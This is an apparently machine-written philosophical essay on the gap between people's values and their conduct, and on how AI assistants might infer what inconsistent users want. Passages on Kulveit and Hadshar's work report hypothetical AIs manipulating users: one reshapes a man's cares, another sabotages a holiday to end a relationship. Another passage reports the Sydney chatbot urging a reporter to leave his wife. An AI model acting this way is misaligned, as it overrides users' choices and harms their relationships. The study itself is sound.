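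A defender of Frankfurt or Watson can fairly reply that neither meant to explain which side of a person is good. Huck's belief in slavery may be both his own and dreadful. But a friend who learns that Huck's conscience speaks for him still has no reason to help him follow it.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) challenged both readings by looking at the end of the novel. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer find Jim locked in a cabin and could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out a prison escape from an adventure story. They put rats, snakes and spiders in the cabin, and Jim damages his teeth when he bites a piece of brass candlestick they have hidden in his food. Huck shows no concern. He never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and he explains Jim's courage by deciding that Jim is "white inside".

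Clarke suggested that by the time Huck met the slave hunters, he had perhaps realised only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves got. That would have been enough to stop him from handing Jim over, but by Arpaly's standard it would not earn him praise. Clarke also noticed that Huck's sympathies follow his principles more closely than Bennett allowed. For example, when Jim talks of getting his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner.

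Clarke accepts that praiseworthy inverse akrasia is possible, but objects that one act fits several explanations and an observer can't see which is true. Suppose Anna has resolved to refuse, sees her grandmother's face fall, and takes a slice. She may have noticed something her resolution left out, as Emily did, or she may just dislike scenes. Her behaviour elsewhere would help show which explanation is right. If she would also take lamb from an uncle she can't stand, her grandmother's feelings probably had little effect on her choice.

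### What a person would want if she knew more

Huck's judgement goes wrong because he has never examined what his society taught him. We could therefore ask what a person would want without such blind spots. In the best-known account of this kind, the philosopher Michael Smith held in 1994 that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational. By his definition, a fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and her desires form the most coherent and unified set possible.

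Smith treated this improved self as an adviser, not an example to copy. He used Watson's squash player to show why. If the loser were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual loser is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, a better-informed Anna who no longer craved lamb could easily sit through the lunch, but she might advise the real Anna to eat something before she goes.

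Smith also expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things. Many philosophers doubt that they would. If these philosophers are right, Anna's idealised values might differ from her brother's even if both knew everything relevant.

David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether one mind could hold the information an ideal adviser would need. To judge between two ways of life, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community is never having known anything else. An adviser who has lived in the city first can't have that experience if she remembers the city, and can't compare the two lives if she forgets it. Similarly, Anna's grandmother eats the roast without ever having thought there was anything to object to, and Anna can no longer do the same.

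Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the process would also change the person too much. To absorb that much information, Anna would need new abilities and probably a different personality, and she could reasonably ask why this stranger should have authority over her. A more modest idealisation, such as giving Anna a good night's sleep and a few facts about farming, would avoid this problem because she would have no reason to regard the result as a stranger. But it might not settle the conflict, since she could be rested and informed and still be torn.

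David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise. We check a clock in good light because the light helps us see the time, which doesn't depend on us. On an account like Smith's, however, what is valuable for Anna depends on her attitudes. Better conditions wouldn't help her see any independent fact, so it is unclear why her improved attitudes should count for more than the ones she has.

Sobel later replied that people want things for what those things really are. If Anna reaches for a slice because she thinks it is nut roast, telling her it is lamb serves a concern she already has. This is a good reason to correct her factual mistakes, but less obviously a reason to give her the most coherent set of desires possible, since she may not want to be that coherent.

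Carlsmith had been inclined to accept a view of this kind, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that a person should value what an idealised version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he raises three problems with it: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity arises because someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Prolonged solitude, a powerful drug and a course in philosophy might all change what Anna values, and she can't tell which changes are improvements and which are corruptions without relying on the values she wants to correct.

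The indeterminacy arises because there are many reasonable ways to idealise Anna, and they lead to different results. Suppose she visits a slaughterhouse and then has a long talk with her grandmother about what the lunches have meant to the family. She may hear the talk as an excuse for what she has just seen. If the talk comes first, she may see the slaughter as a harm to be accepted for the sake of something she loves. Both versions of Anna had the same two experiences and know the same facts. No further fact about the actual Anna makes one of them her true idealised self.

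Carlsmith also imagined a vastly enlarged version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose favourite world he can't understand. Given the choice between creating that world and one full of happy puppies, he thought the puppies were a fairly safe bet, because he can already see their appeal.

Carlsmith used "passivity" to mean the hope that the answer already exists in facts about the self one would become, and one only has to find it. He concluded that people can't always defer to such a self and have to "actively create" themselves. People can still be wrong about how to get what they value, and they can decide how much weight to give the opinions of various imagined advisers.

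Smith could answer that the two Annas would agree if both kept learning and reflecting for long enough. Perhaps they would, but nobody can test this. Imagined advisers are most useful where they already agree. If every version of herself that Anna can picture would tell her grandmother the truth about being a vegetarian, Anna has a good reason to tell her, even if those versions would disagree about the lamb.

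### One lunch and several verdicts

If Anna eats one Sunday after calmly judging that it would be best to refuse, the accounts differ on which side of the conflict speaks for her, partly depending on why she ate.

| What has authority | If her appetite moved her | If her grandmother's disappointment moved her |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order volitions | Refusing speaks for her, because she wants her appetite to lose | Eating may speak for her, if she wants her grandmother's feelings to move her |
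| Her calm judgement | Refusing | Refusing, because she took her grandmother into account on Saturday |
| The reasons she responds to, whether or not she has judged them best | Probably refusing, since a liking for lamb is a weak reason by her own lights | Eating, if her judgement overlooked how much a refusal would hurt |
| Her idealised values | Depends on the idealisation | Depends on the idealisation |

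A friend should therefore find out why Anna ate before choosing a theory. Most of the accounts agree that the friend should help her to refuse if she ate only out of appetite. They disagree if she ate because of the look on her grandmother's face, and the friend would then be unwise to treat her lapse as a failure of willpower.

Anna's calm judgement is the best place to start, because she can state it, defend it and revise it. But it should not be treated as final. When a feeling repeatedly gets in the way of a judgement, as Emily's did for years, the person has reason to ask what the judgement has left out. This approach is close to what Bennett recommended, and it doesn't require deciding in advance whether the feeling or the judgement represents the real Anna.

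### Whether a person has to agree with herself

All these accounts could leave Anna with two values that she endorses and can't fully satisfy together. In 2008, Niko Kolodny questioned the idea that she must then give one of them up because it is irrational to be at odds with oneself. Suppose someone believes both that a train leaves at one and that it doesn't. Her evidence can't adequately support both beliefs, so she lacks good reason for at least one of them and should drop that one. She can correct herself just by paying attention to her reasons, and she has no extra reason to do so for the sake of coherence.

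Kolodny also doubted whether it is worth being disposed to be coherent, apart from being disposed to follow one's reasons. A person who only wants her attitudes to fit together will be as content to drop the good one as the bad one, and Huck could have made his fit together by handing Jim over.

Michael Bratman defended coherence by arguing that people make plans to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what other people are doing. Anna's mother needs to know how many are coming to lunch. If Anna plans to be there and also plans to spend the day at the other end of the country, one of the plans will fail. This explains why coherent plans are usually useful, but an incoherent plan may occasionally do no harm, so Bratman added a more general argument. A person governs her own life only if there is an answer to where she stands, and there is no answer if her intentions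 conflict. So if she has reason to govern herself, she has reason to make her intentions coherent.

The argument can't be stronger than the reason to govern oneself, and Huck's case suggests that other reasons sometimes outweigh that one. The argument is also about intentions. Anna can't intend both to eat the lamb and to refuse it, but she can still value both the animal's life and the family meal.

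Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, asks separately how decisions affect a person's reasons and how they affect what it is rational for her to do, and thinks there are good grounds for answering the two questions differently. Anna's resolution on Saturday did not change how much the lamb's life mattered, but having made it, she may be irrational if she eats without reconsidering. She can repair this irrationality by keeping the resolution or by thinking again, and neither requires her to stop caring about her grandmother.

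Patricia Marino went further in 2011 and argued that a person's values can be inconsistent without damaging her. She was answering Frankfurt, among others, who had treated ambivalence as a threat to the self. Like Marcus, Marino counts two values as inconsistent only if no possible world contains both things valued. Anna's values about lunch are consistent by this definition, but she would have inconsistent values if she valued both being entirely independent of her family and being unable to imagine life without them. Marino argued that even such inconsistency is no worse for a person than the conflicts that circumstances force on everyone. A woman who has too few hours for both her painting and her children has to divide her time and live with what she misses, and the possibility of a world with longer days does little to help her.

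The *money pump* doesn't refute Marino, because it exploits a cycle in a person's preferences, and someone can value two incompatible things while keeping to a fixed policy about when each comes first. Some people are too divided to keep such a policy. Watson suspected that when a person is badly enough split, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none, and Frankfurt feared that she would be unable to act. A practical sign of trouble would be that Anna can no longer make a plan and keep it. If she tells her family that she will eat the roast at Christmas and on her grandmother's birthday, and bring her own dish on other Sundays, she may feel torn at every lunch and still have a plan that her family can rely on.

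## What an AI should follow when the person it serves is inconsistent

Anna's family can rely on her plan because she has told them about it. An AI system may have much less information. A shopping assistant, for example, might have only the records of what Anna has bought. Someone then has to decide how it should infer what she wants from those records, and what it should do if she wants two things that conflict.

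AI researchers often approach the first problem with *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program observes what someone does and infers a *reward function*, which scores how much each action is worth to her in each situation. This is easiest if she always takes the action with the highest score. An akratic person doesn't, so her actions are a poor guide to what she judges best.

### What conduct leaves open

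Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program cannot solve this problem by observing a person's behavior alone, however much of it the program observes. In their model, a person's behavior is explained by her reward function and a *planner*, which turns that function into actions and contains all her good reasoning as well as her biases, habits and lapses. A pair of planner and reward function fits her behavior if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what she does.

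Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. She throws away half-full packets at night and buys new ones in the morning. Each row of this table gives a full explanation of her behavior.

| | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To stop smoking | Sensibly, except that she gives in when she sees cigarettes on sale |
| 2 | To go on smoking | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, except that she gives in when she sees cigarettes on sale |
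| 3 | Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| 4 | The opposite of what she does at each moment | She always picks the worst option |
| 5 | Nothing | She has habits that would be the same whatever she wanted |

More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. What she says doesn't settle what she wants either, because speaking is also behavior. In row 3, she wants to smoke in the morning and wants to say in the evening that she would like to stop.

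When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior. Rows 3, 4 and 5 contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. Row 1 probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify which cigarettes were mistakes and how bad each mistake was. A programmer can turn row 1 into row 2 by adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner, so these two rows are about equally simple, although they imply opposite things about what she wants.

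The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which row 1 was a single character. The claim that row 1 is longer than rows 3 to 5 is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how complicated human biases are. But the result about rows 1 and 2 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is troubling even without it, because an assistant that settled on row 2 would try to keep her supplied with cigarettes.

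### The assumptions that fill the gap

The smoker's friends would dismiss row 2 at once. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. For example, her friends assume that people usually pursue what they want, which rules out rows 2 and 4. They may also assume that someone who repeatedly regrets a choice, and takes trouble to avoid it, probably didn't want it, which counts against row 3. They could not have learned either assumption from observation alone, because every row fits everything they have observed.

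People don't share all these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other choice. The smoker's opinion of her own rationality might also depend on how and when someone asks her.

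Engineers therefore have to supply assumptions. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference in their value. (The formula also has a constant for how reliable the person is, which we can set to 1.) Suppose the smoker has cigarettes within reach on 30 occasions and smokes on 29. The odds are 29 to 1, so the program calculates that smoking is worth about 3.4 points more to her than abstaining. If her addiction gets worse and she smokes on 299 occasions out of 300, the estimate rises to 5.7, because the program cannot represent a mistake that she makes nearly every time.

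An engineer can instead have the AI assume that people have a particular weakness, such as the steep discounting of delayed rewards that Ainslie described. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a more general assumption called *resource rationality*. It treats apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible use of limited time, attention and memory, and gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. The smoker's decision to quit, made over a quiet weekend, would then count for more than her decision to grab a packet on her way to work.

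Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this might succeed where a preference for simplicity fails. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice. Addiction also fits resource rationality poorly. The smoker has had years to think about cigarettes, so her trouble isn't a lack of thinking time.

Any such assumption implies a view about which part of a person has authority. Giving more weight to careful deliberation comes close to Watson's view that a person's calm judgement represents what she really wants. It might also lead an assistant to conclude that Huckleberry Finn really wanted to hand Jim over, and that his failure to do so was a lapse.

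A person's reasoning could provide evidence about what they want that their behavior doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which it was, but they would need to know what each step meant, and nobody can yet identify such steps and their meanings in a human brain.

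### What recommender systems learn from clicks

Engineers already build systems that use people's behavior to infer what they want. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos to show someone, often by predicting what she will click on or watch. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the analogy of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who took this as a sign that he wanted more would refill the bowl, but the guest might have been hoping someone would take it away.

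In their model, a user has two selves. "System 2" thinks ahead, and "system 1" acts on impulse. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, she gets nothing further from watching, but she may not be able to leave. There is a probability p that an item hooks system 1, which then goes straight on to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. Let v be the average value of an item she still wants, and W the value of what she could do elsewhere in the same time. If she visits at all, then on average:

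- the number of items she watches is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- her net benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items she watches | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

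In the last row, visiting would leave her worse off than staying away, so she quits. The number of items she watches peaks at 7.5, where her benefit falls to zero.

If the platform's staff could see only how much she watched, they would be pleased by the rise from five items to six, but they couldn't tell whether she watched more because the content was better or because it hooked her. If better content made her want six items and none of them hooked her, her benefit would be 3 instead of 1.5. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

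They also choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They acknowledge that she could instead be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, in which case the model shows only that one self gains at the other's expense. But a platform's staff can look for signs of which description fits, by surveying users about whether they regret the time they spent or by checking how many leave when the site suggests a break. If more users ask for such breaks as the content becomes more engaging, they are doing something like paying £10 to keep lamb off their plates.

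Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter users' clicks matched their stated preferences. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predictions of actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

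Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But overall, users rated its tweets only slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the people who wrote those tweets came across as much angrier, by 0.75.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that each user had said she most wanted. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but partisanship fell almost entirely because the user saw fewer tweets from her political opponents. The tweets contained less hostility towards her own side but about as much towards the other side.

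The result is tentative because the pool of tweets was small and the algorithm had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, a user who values hearing both sides could get less of what she values from a system that follows her stated preferences tweet by tweet.

### Copying people or taking them at their word

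An engineer who has both kinds of evidence therefore faces a dilemma. A system that copies what people do will copy their lapses too. It will order lamb for Anna and cigarettes for the smoker, more reliably the more often they give in. But a system that follows what people profess may rely on a flattering self-description or a principle they have never examined. Most of the professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey who claimed to answer every email from a student did not, so an assistant that believed them would be wrong about how they worked. If Huck had told such an assistant what he thought was right, it would have helped him turn Jim in.

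Combining the evidence from Anna's words and her conduct helps if the two differ because of a factual mistake or a careless answer. The assistant can tell her that a soup contains beef stock, or ask whether she wants meat this Sunday instead of asking about meat in general. If the two differ because she really is akratic, averaging them, for example by ordering half as much lamb, would follow neither her judgement nor her appetite.

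### Six things an assistant could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for an AI that serves one person. Suppose the smoker has an AI assistant that does her shopping. On Sunday she tells it not to order any more cigarettes, and on Wednesday, after a bad day at work, she tells it to order a carton. She values both her health and running her own life.

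| Target | What the assistant follows | What it does on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Orders, if the latest instruction wins |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she tells it | Orders, if the latest intention wins |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Orders |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Probably refuses |
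| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Refuses for her health, or orders for her autonomy |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | Depends on which value comes first |

Gabriel's main objection to having an AI follow instructions is that it may take them too literally, as when King Midas's wish left him surrounded by gold. Following intentions avoids this, but the smoker's two requests conflict even though the assistant understands both and she meant each one when she made it.

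Gabriel points out three problems with relying on revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction. They also adapt to what they can get, so a person who has had few opportunities may ask for little. And their behaviour doesn't show what they would prefer in situations they have rarely been in, such as emergencies.

Ideal preferences, which Gabriel also calls informed preferences, correct mistakes about facts and about how to get what one wants. But the smoker already knows what cigarettes do to her lungs, so more information may not change her preferences much. Gabriel also notes, following the philosopher David Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons perfectly about means can still have harmful ends. If being rational also requires wanting the right things, someone has to say what those are, and philosophers disagree about this.

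Gabriel thinks people agree more about interests, because most accept that health, shelter, relationships and some control over one's life are good for a person. But in this case two of these conflict. An action can also be in a person's interest even though she has no right to do it, as stealing sometimes is.

Gabriel prefers values as the target, partly because a moral principle can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. If the smoker lives alone and smokes outdoors, the assistant shouldn't overrule her under this principle. But she has wished for two things this week, and the principle gives the assistant no way to decide which of them counts as her wish. Gabriel acknowledges that it is difficult to decide which values an AI should follow and who has the right to choose them. He is mostly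 concerned with disagreement between people, but both difficulties arise even when the smoker is the only person involved.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. An assistant using this definition could ask the smoker which choices she is proud of and what she was paying attention to when she made them. She might mention quitting a job where her boss watched everything she did, and giving up cigarettes one winter for her daughter. The assistant would learn that she cares about independence and about her daughter, but it would still have to find out which matters more to her on a Wednesday night.

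### A person made of parts

Kulveit and Hadshar's *The self-unalignment problem* models a person as a set of parts, which suits the smoker well. Her parts share one picture of the world, and an *aggregation rule* turns what they want into what she does. "What she wants" could then mean what the rule produces, what each part wants, or what a better rule would produce.

Suppose someone is deciding how to spend an evening, and three of her parts rate two options from 0 to 10.

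| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for a run | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Watch a film | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the assistant counts one vote for each part of the person, the film wins by two to one. If it adds up the parts' ratings, the run wins by 14 to 12. Both methods start from the same preferences, so the results differ only because of how the assistant combines them.

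Adding the ratings makes sense only if a point means the same for every part, and part 1 may use bigger numbers than the others. If its ratings count for half as much, the film wins by 12 to 9. Multiplying the original ratings instead makes the run win by 40 to 0, and halving one part's ratings would halve both products without changing the winner. But multiplying depends on where each part's scale starts. If part 1 had rated the run 12 and the film 2, instead of 10 and 0, the film would win by 72 to 48. The ratings alone don't show which scale is right.

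An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing a rule by finding another option. If all three parts would give 6 to a short run followed by the film, part 1 does better than with the film alone and no part does worse, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*. The new option isn't a Pareto improvement on the long run, because part 1 would lose four points.

Kulveit and Hadshar describe three ways in which existing proposals would deal with such a person, and find problems with all of them.

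An assistant that follows what the rule produces does what the whole person asks for, so it neglects any part of the person that the rule ignores. Changing the person may also be the easiest way to satisfy a request. In their example, someone asks an AI to help him be more productive at work, and the AI makes him stop caring about his friends, family and sport.

*Following the parts.* The assistant works out what each part of the person wants and combines these wishes by a better rule than the person's own, so it may override what she decided. Suppose a woman asks an AI to choose a holiday for her and her partner. After simulating years of her thoughts, the AI concludes that she is only with him because she is afraid of living alone. It books a dreadful holiday so that they will quarrel and break up.

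*Representing the whole person.* The assistant learns the person's parts, the rule and her picture of the world together, as a large neural network might. It is often unclear what should happen next. If the assistant thinks further than she could, some parts may gain influence because their goals are easier to compute. For example, "smoke now" is a simpler goal than "be the kind of mother my daughter can trust".

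A theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch raises a similar worry about parts of a person that disagree about how the world works. Suppose an AI serves several parties and always helps one when it can do so without hurting another. Over time it must give most weight to the party whose beliefs best predict what the AI observes. Kulveit and Hadshar find this rather cruel. If one part of the smoker expects her to fail and another expects her to succeed, every relapse would give the pessimistic part more say over what happens to her.

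They also give a real example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a striking story, which the chatbot gave him. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that almost any behaviour can look aligned with somebody if nobody has said how the system should deal with conflicting wishes. They don't claim that the chatbot understood the reporter's wishes.

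### Building one set of wishes out of many

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Applied to one person, it is a version of the idealised values discussed earlier. It works best when someone already disowns one side of the conflict, as the smoker disowns her craving on most days. It helps Anna less, because different ways of idealising her may produce no common wish for the AI to follow.

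Kulveit and Hadshar think Yudkowsky is at least aiming at the right problem. But they say his proposal is far from well defined as engineering, and ask what it would mean as a training objective or a piece of code. They also consider letting people deliberate about their values for thousands of years, but object that an AI would already have to be well aligned to run such a process without spoiling it.

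In 2019, Armstrong proposed a more piecemeal method that starts from a person's *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons she makes when she imagines how things might go. The smoker may picture her daughter finding an ashtray and feel that this would be worse than an evening of craving. She may also picture a party without cigarettes and feel that it would be dull. The AI would collect many such comparisons, weigh them, and combine them into a single scoring of outcomes, taking account of which preferences she wants to count for more. Treating these comparisons as evidence of what she wants is a normative assumption of the kind that he and Mindermann proved necessary.

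This method gives an engineer more information, but preferences about preferences can conflict too. The smoker wants her wish to quit to outweigh her urge to smoke. She also wants to stop fighting with herself, which she could do by accepting that she smokes. Depending on which of these wishes the AI gives extra weight, it ends up with a woman who is glad to be struggling or one who is glad to have given up the struggle. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that there may be many such stable results, perhaps infinitely many.

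### Following the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have made the problem harder by looking for the right set of preferences to satisfy. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. Anna prefers the roast to bringing her own dish because bringing a dish would slight the cook. If the family moves the lunch to a restaurant, that reason no longer applies, but an assistant that had stored only her ranking would still order the roast.

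They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by each of her values separately, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. The second stage may leave some options unranked. A single score for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. When Anna was torn between veterinary training and teaching, she didn't think either career was better, but she didn't think they were equal either.

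In their view, an assistant should follow the norms of its role, as a good human assistant would. They argue that existing training methods already work a little like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare a model's answers usually judge them by a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than by which they would enjoy more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best. It respects her values, which may take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and leaves her free to change them. It also considers other people's interests. If Anna asked such an assistant to order the usual things for Sunday, it might point out that the order includes lamb and ask whether she would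 like something else as well.

These norms let the assistant act without first solving Anna's conflict for her. They also allow for people to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained on people's preferences reflects them as they were when researchers collected the data, and doesn't update automatically as its users change. An assistant that expects Anna's values to develop has a reason to ask her about them again next year.

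Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single score for each option is good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another. Anna's lamb is part of her groceries, but her case doesn't refute them because they exclude tasks that involve sharp moral dilemmas. It does mean that an assistant has to notice when a routine order involves such a dilemma. To do that, it has to know something about her values, so it still faces the problem of inferring them.

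The norms can also conflict. If the smoker's values take priority over what she asks for at the moment, the assistant should question Wednesday's order, but if it should also respect her autonomy, it can't keep questioning her indefinitely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to settle such matters, and think society as a whole should decide what good assistance is. A sensible human assistant would probably ask her which of her two instructions stands. Her answer may depend on when he asks, since she wants a cigarette on Wednesday evening but not on Sunday morning.

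## The case for enhancing people so that they live by their values

The smoker could also try to change herself, so that by Wednesday evening she no longer wants a cigarette and her two instructions agree. Smokers already use nicotine patches for this. Supporters of enhancement ask whether healthy people like Anna could do something similar when they fall short of their own values.

Their argument has four premises:

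1. People sometimes fail to live by standards they accept.
2. Some of these failures have causes in their motives, judgement or will.
3. An intervention could weaken those causes.
4. The people who fail would endorse the result.

If all four are true of Anna, she has a reason to use the intervention, though side effects, cost or a simpler remedy could outweigh it.

The studies of students and professors support the first premise for some people, but for fewer than a quick comparison of what people say with what they do would suggest. The second premise is only partly true of Anna, since one reason she eats lamb on Sundays is that her mother serves it. The fourth premise distinguishes helping Anna from remaking her. She has to endorse the result beforehand, and preferably afterwards too, because a drug that ended her concern for animals might leave her perfectly content even though she would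 refuse it if someone offered it to her today.

### Emotions that get in the way

According to Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way she can reasonably expect to give her morally better motives overall than she would otherwise have had. By a motive he means a mental or neural state that will cause someone to act unless another motive opposes it. Improving one motive isn't enough if the change makes the others worse. Both education and a pill can count as moral enhancement on this definition.

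Douglas wanted a counterexample to the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. Opponents often argue that enhancement harms other people. For example, someone who makes herself cleverer may beat others to a job. This objection has little force against moral enhancement, because one person's better motives usually benefit everyone else.

Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some favouring correct reasoning, some sympathy, and some a mixture. Douglas therefore looked for *counter-moral emotions*, which are bad motives on any plausible view or interfere with all the good ones. His examples are aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion can distort a person's reasoning and stop her from feeling sympathy, so philosophers who favour either reasoning or sympathy have reason to want less of it.

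Douglas then imagines Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens an emotion. The pill has no side effects, and Smith can choose it freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas compares him with Jones, who could weaken the same emotion through reflection and effort. Jones clearly has a reason to do so, and the most natural explanations of that reason, such as the good it would do, also apply to Smith. Douglas concludes that it is probably permissible for Smith to take the pill. His assumptions remove most of what would worry a real patient, so the argument supports thinking that taking such a pill could be permissible, but doesn't support taking any existing one.

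Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, gives the more realistic example of James, a district judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that emotional responses from his childhood still incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug could reduce this bias. If he believes in equal treatment but doesn't provide it, he has a value–conduct gap. He need not be akratic (knowingly acting against his own judgment), because the bias may affect a sentence without his noticing.

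Douglas' definition doesn't require any inconsistency, however. Weakening the racism of a judge who was proud of it would also improve his motives. But it would take him further from his own values, so the argument from inconsistency would give him no reason to take the drug.

Many people may not want such changes. Douglas cites a survey about enhancing nineteen traits, in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. This counts against the fourth premise, though someone who doesn't want to be kinder in general might still want help with one resolution she keeps breaking.

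### Technology that has outpaced moral psychology

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate their 2008 argument that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. People can now affect the whole planet, but they still care mostly about those close to them. Scientific progress gives more and more people the power to kill millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use this power. The worst outcome, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They conclude that researchers should look for biomedical means of moral enhancement because education probably won't be enough.

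The argument also relies on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The British bioethicist John Harris disagrees. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped to stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those lives only because somebody else had put them in danger, which rarely happens. They also compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card brings the house down but protecting one card isn't enough to keep it standing.

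Persson and Savulescu's reply is convincing about how often ordinary people get the chance to kill or save. But their main argument doesn't depend on people being inconsistent. A terrorist who releases a virus may be living by his values with great discipline, and more willpower would make him more dangerous. He wouldn't endorse having his values changed, so a voluntary programme would miss him. This helps explain why they wrote in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

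Persson and Savulescu also have an argument that starts from inconsistency. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they consider people who believe they ought to help the global poor but feel too little sympathy to do so when they would rather spend the money on themselves. More sympathy would make them more likely to do what they already think they ought to do. *Rage against the authority machines* quotes Persson and Savulescu's view that a moral enhancer must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what they think they ought to do. That condition is too weak by itself, because strengthening this disposition in Huckleberry Finn, who believed he ought to turn Jim in, would have sent Jim back to slavery. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral action also takes sound judgement.

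The philosopher Vojin Rakić focuses on the gap between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it. He thinks biomedical enhancement could help close this gap, but he opposes making it compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports his argument that compulsion would take away an essential part of human existence and itself be a form of Ultimate Harm. His version fits the four premises closely because it addresses akrasia and leaves the decision to the person. But it offers little protection against terrorists because they are unlikely to volunteer.

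### Help with giving up meat

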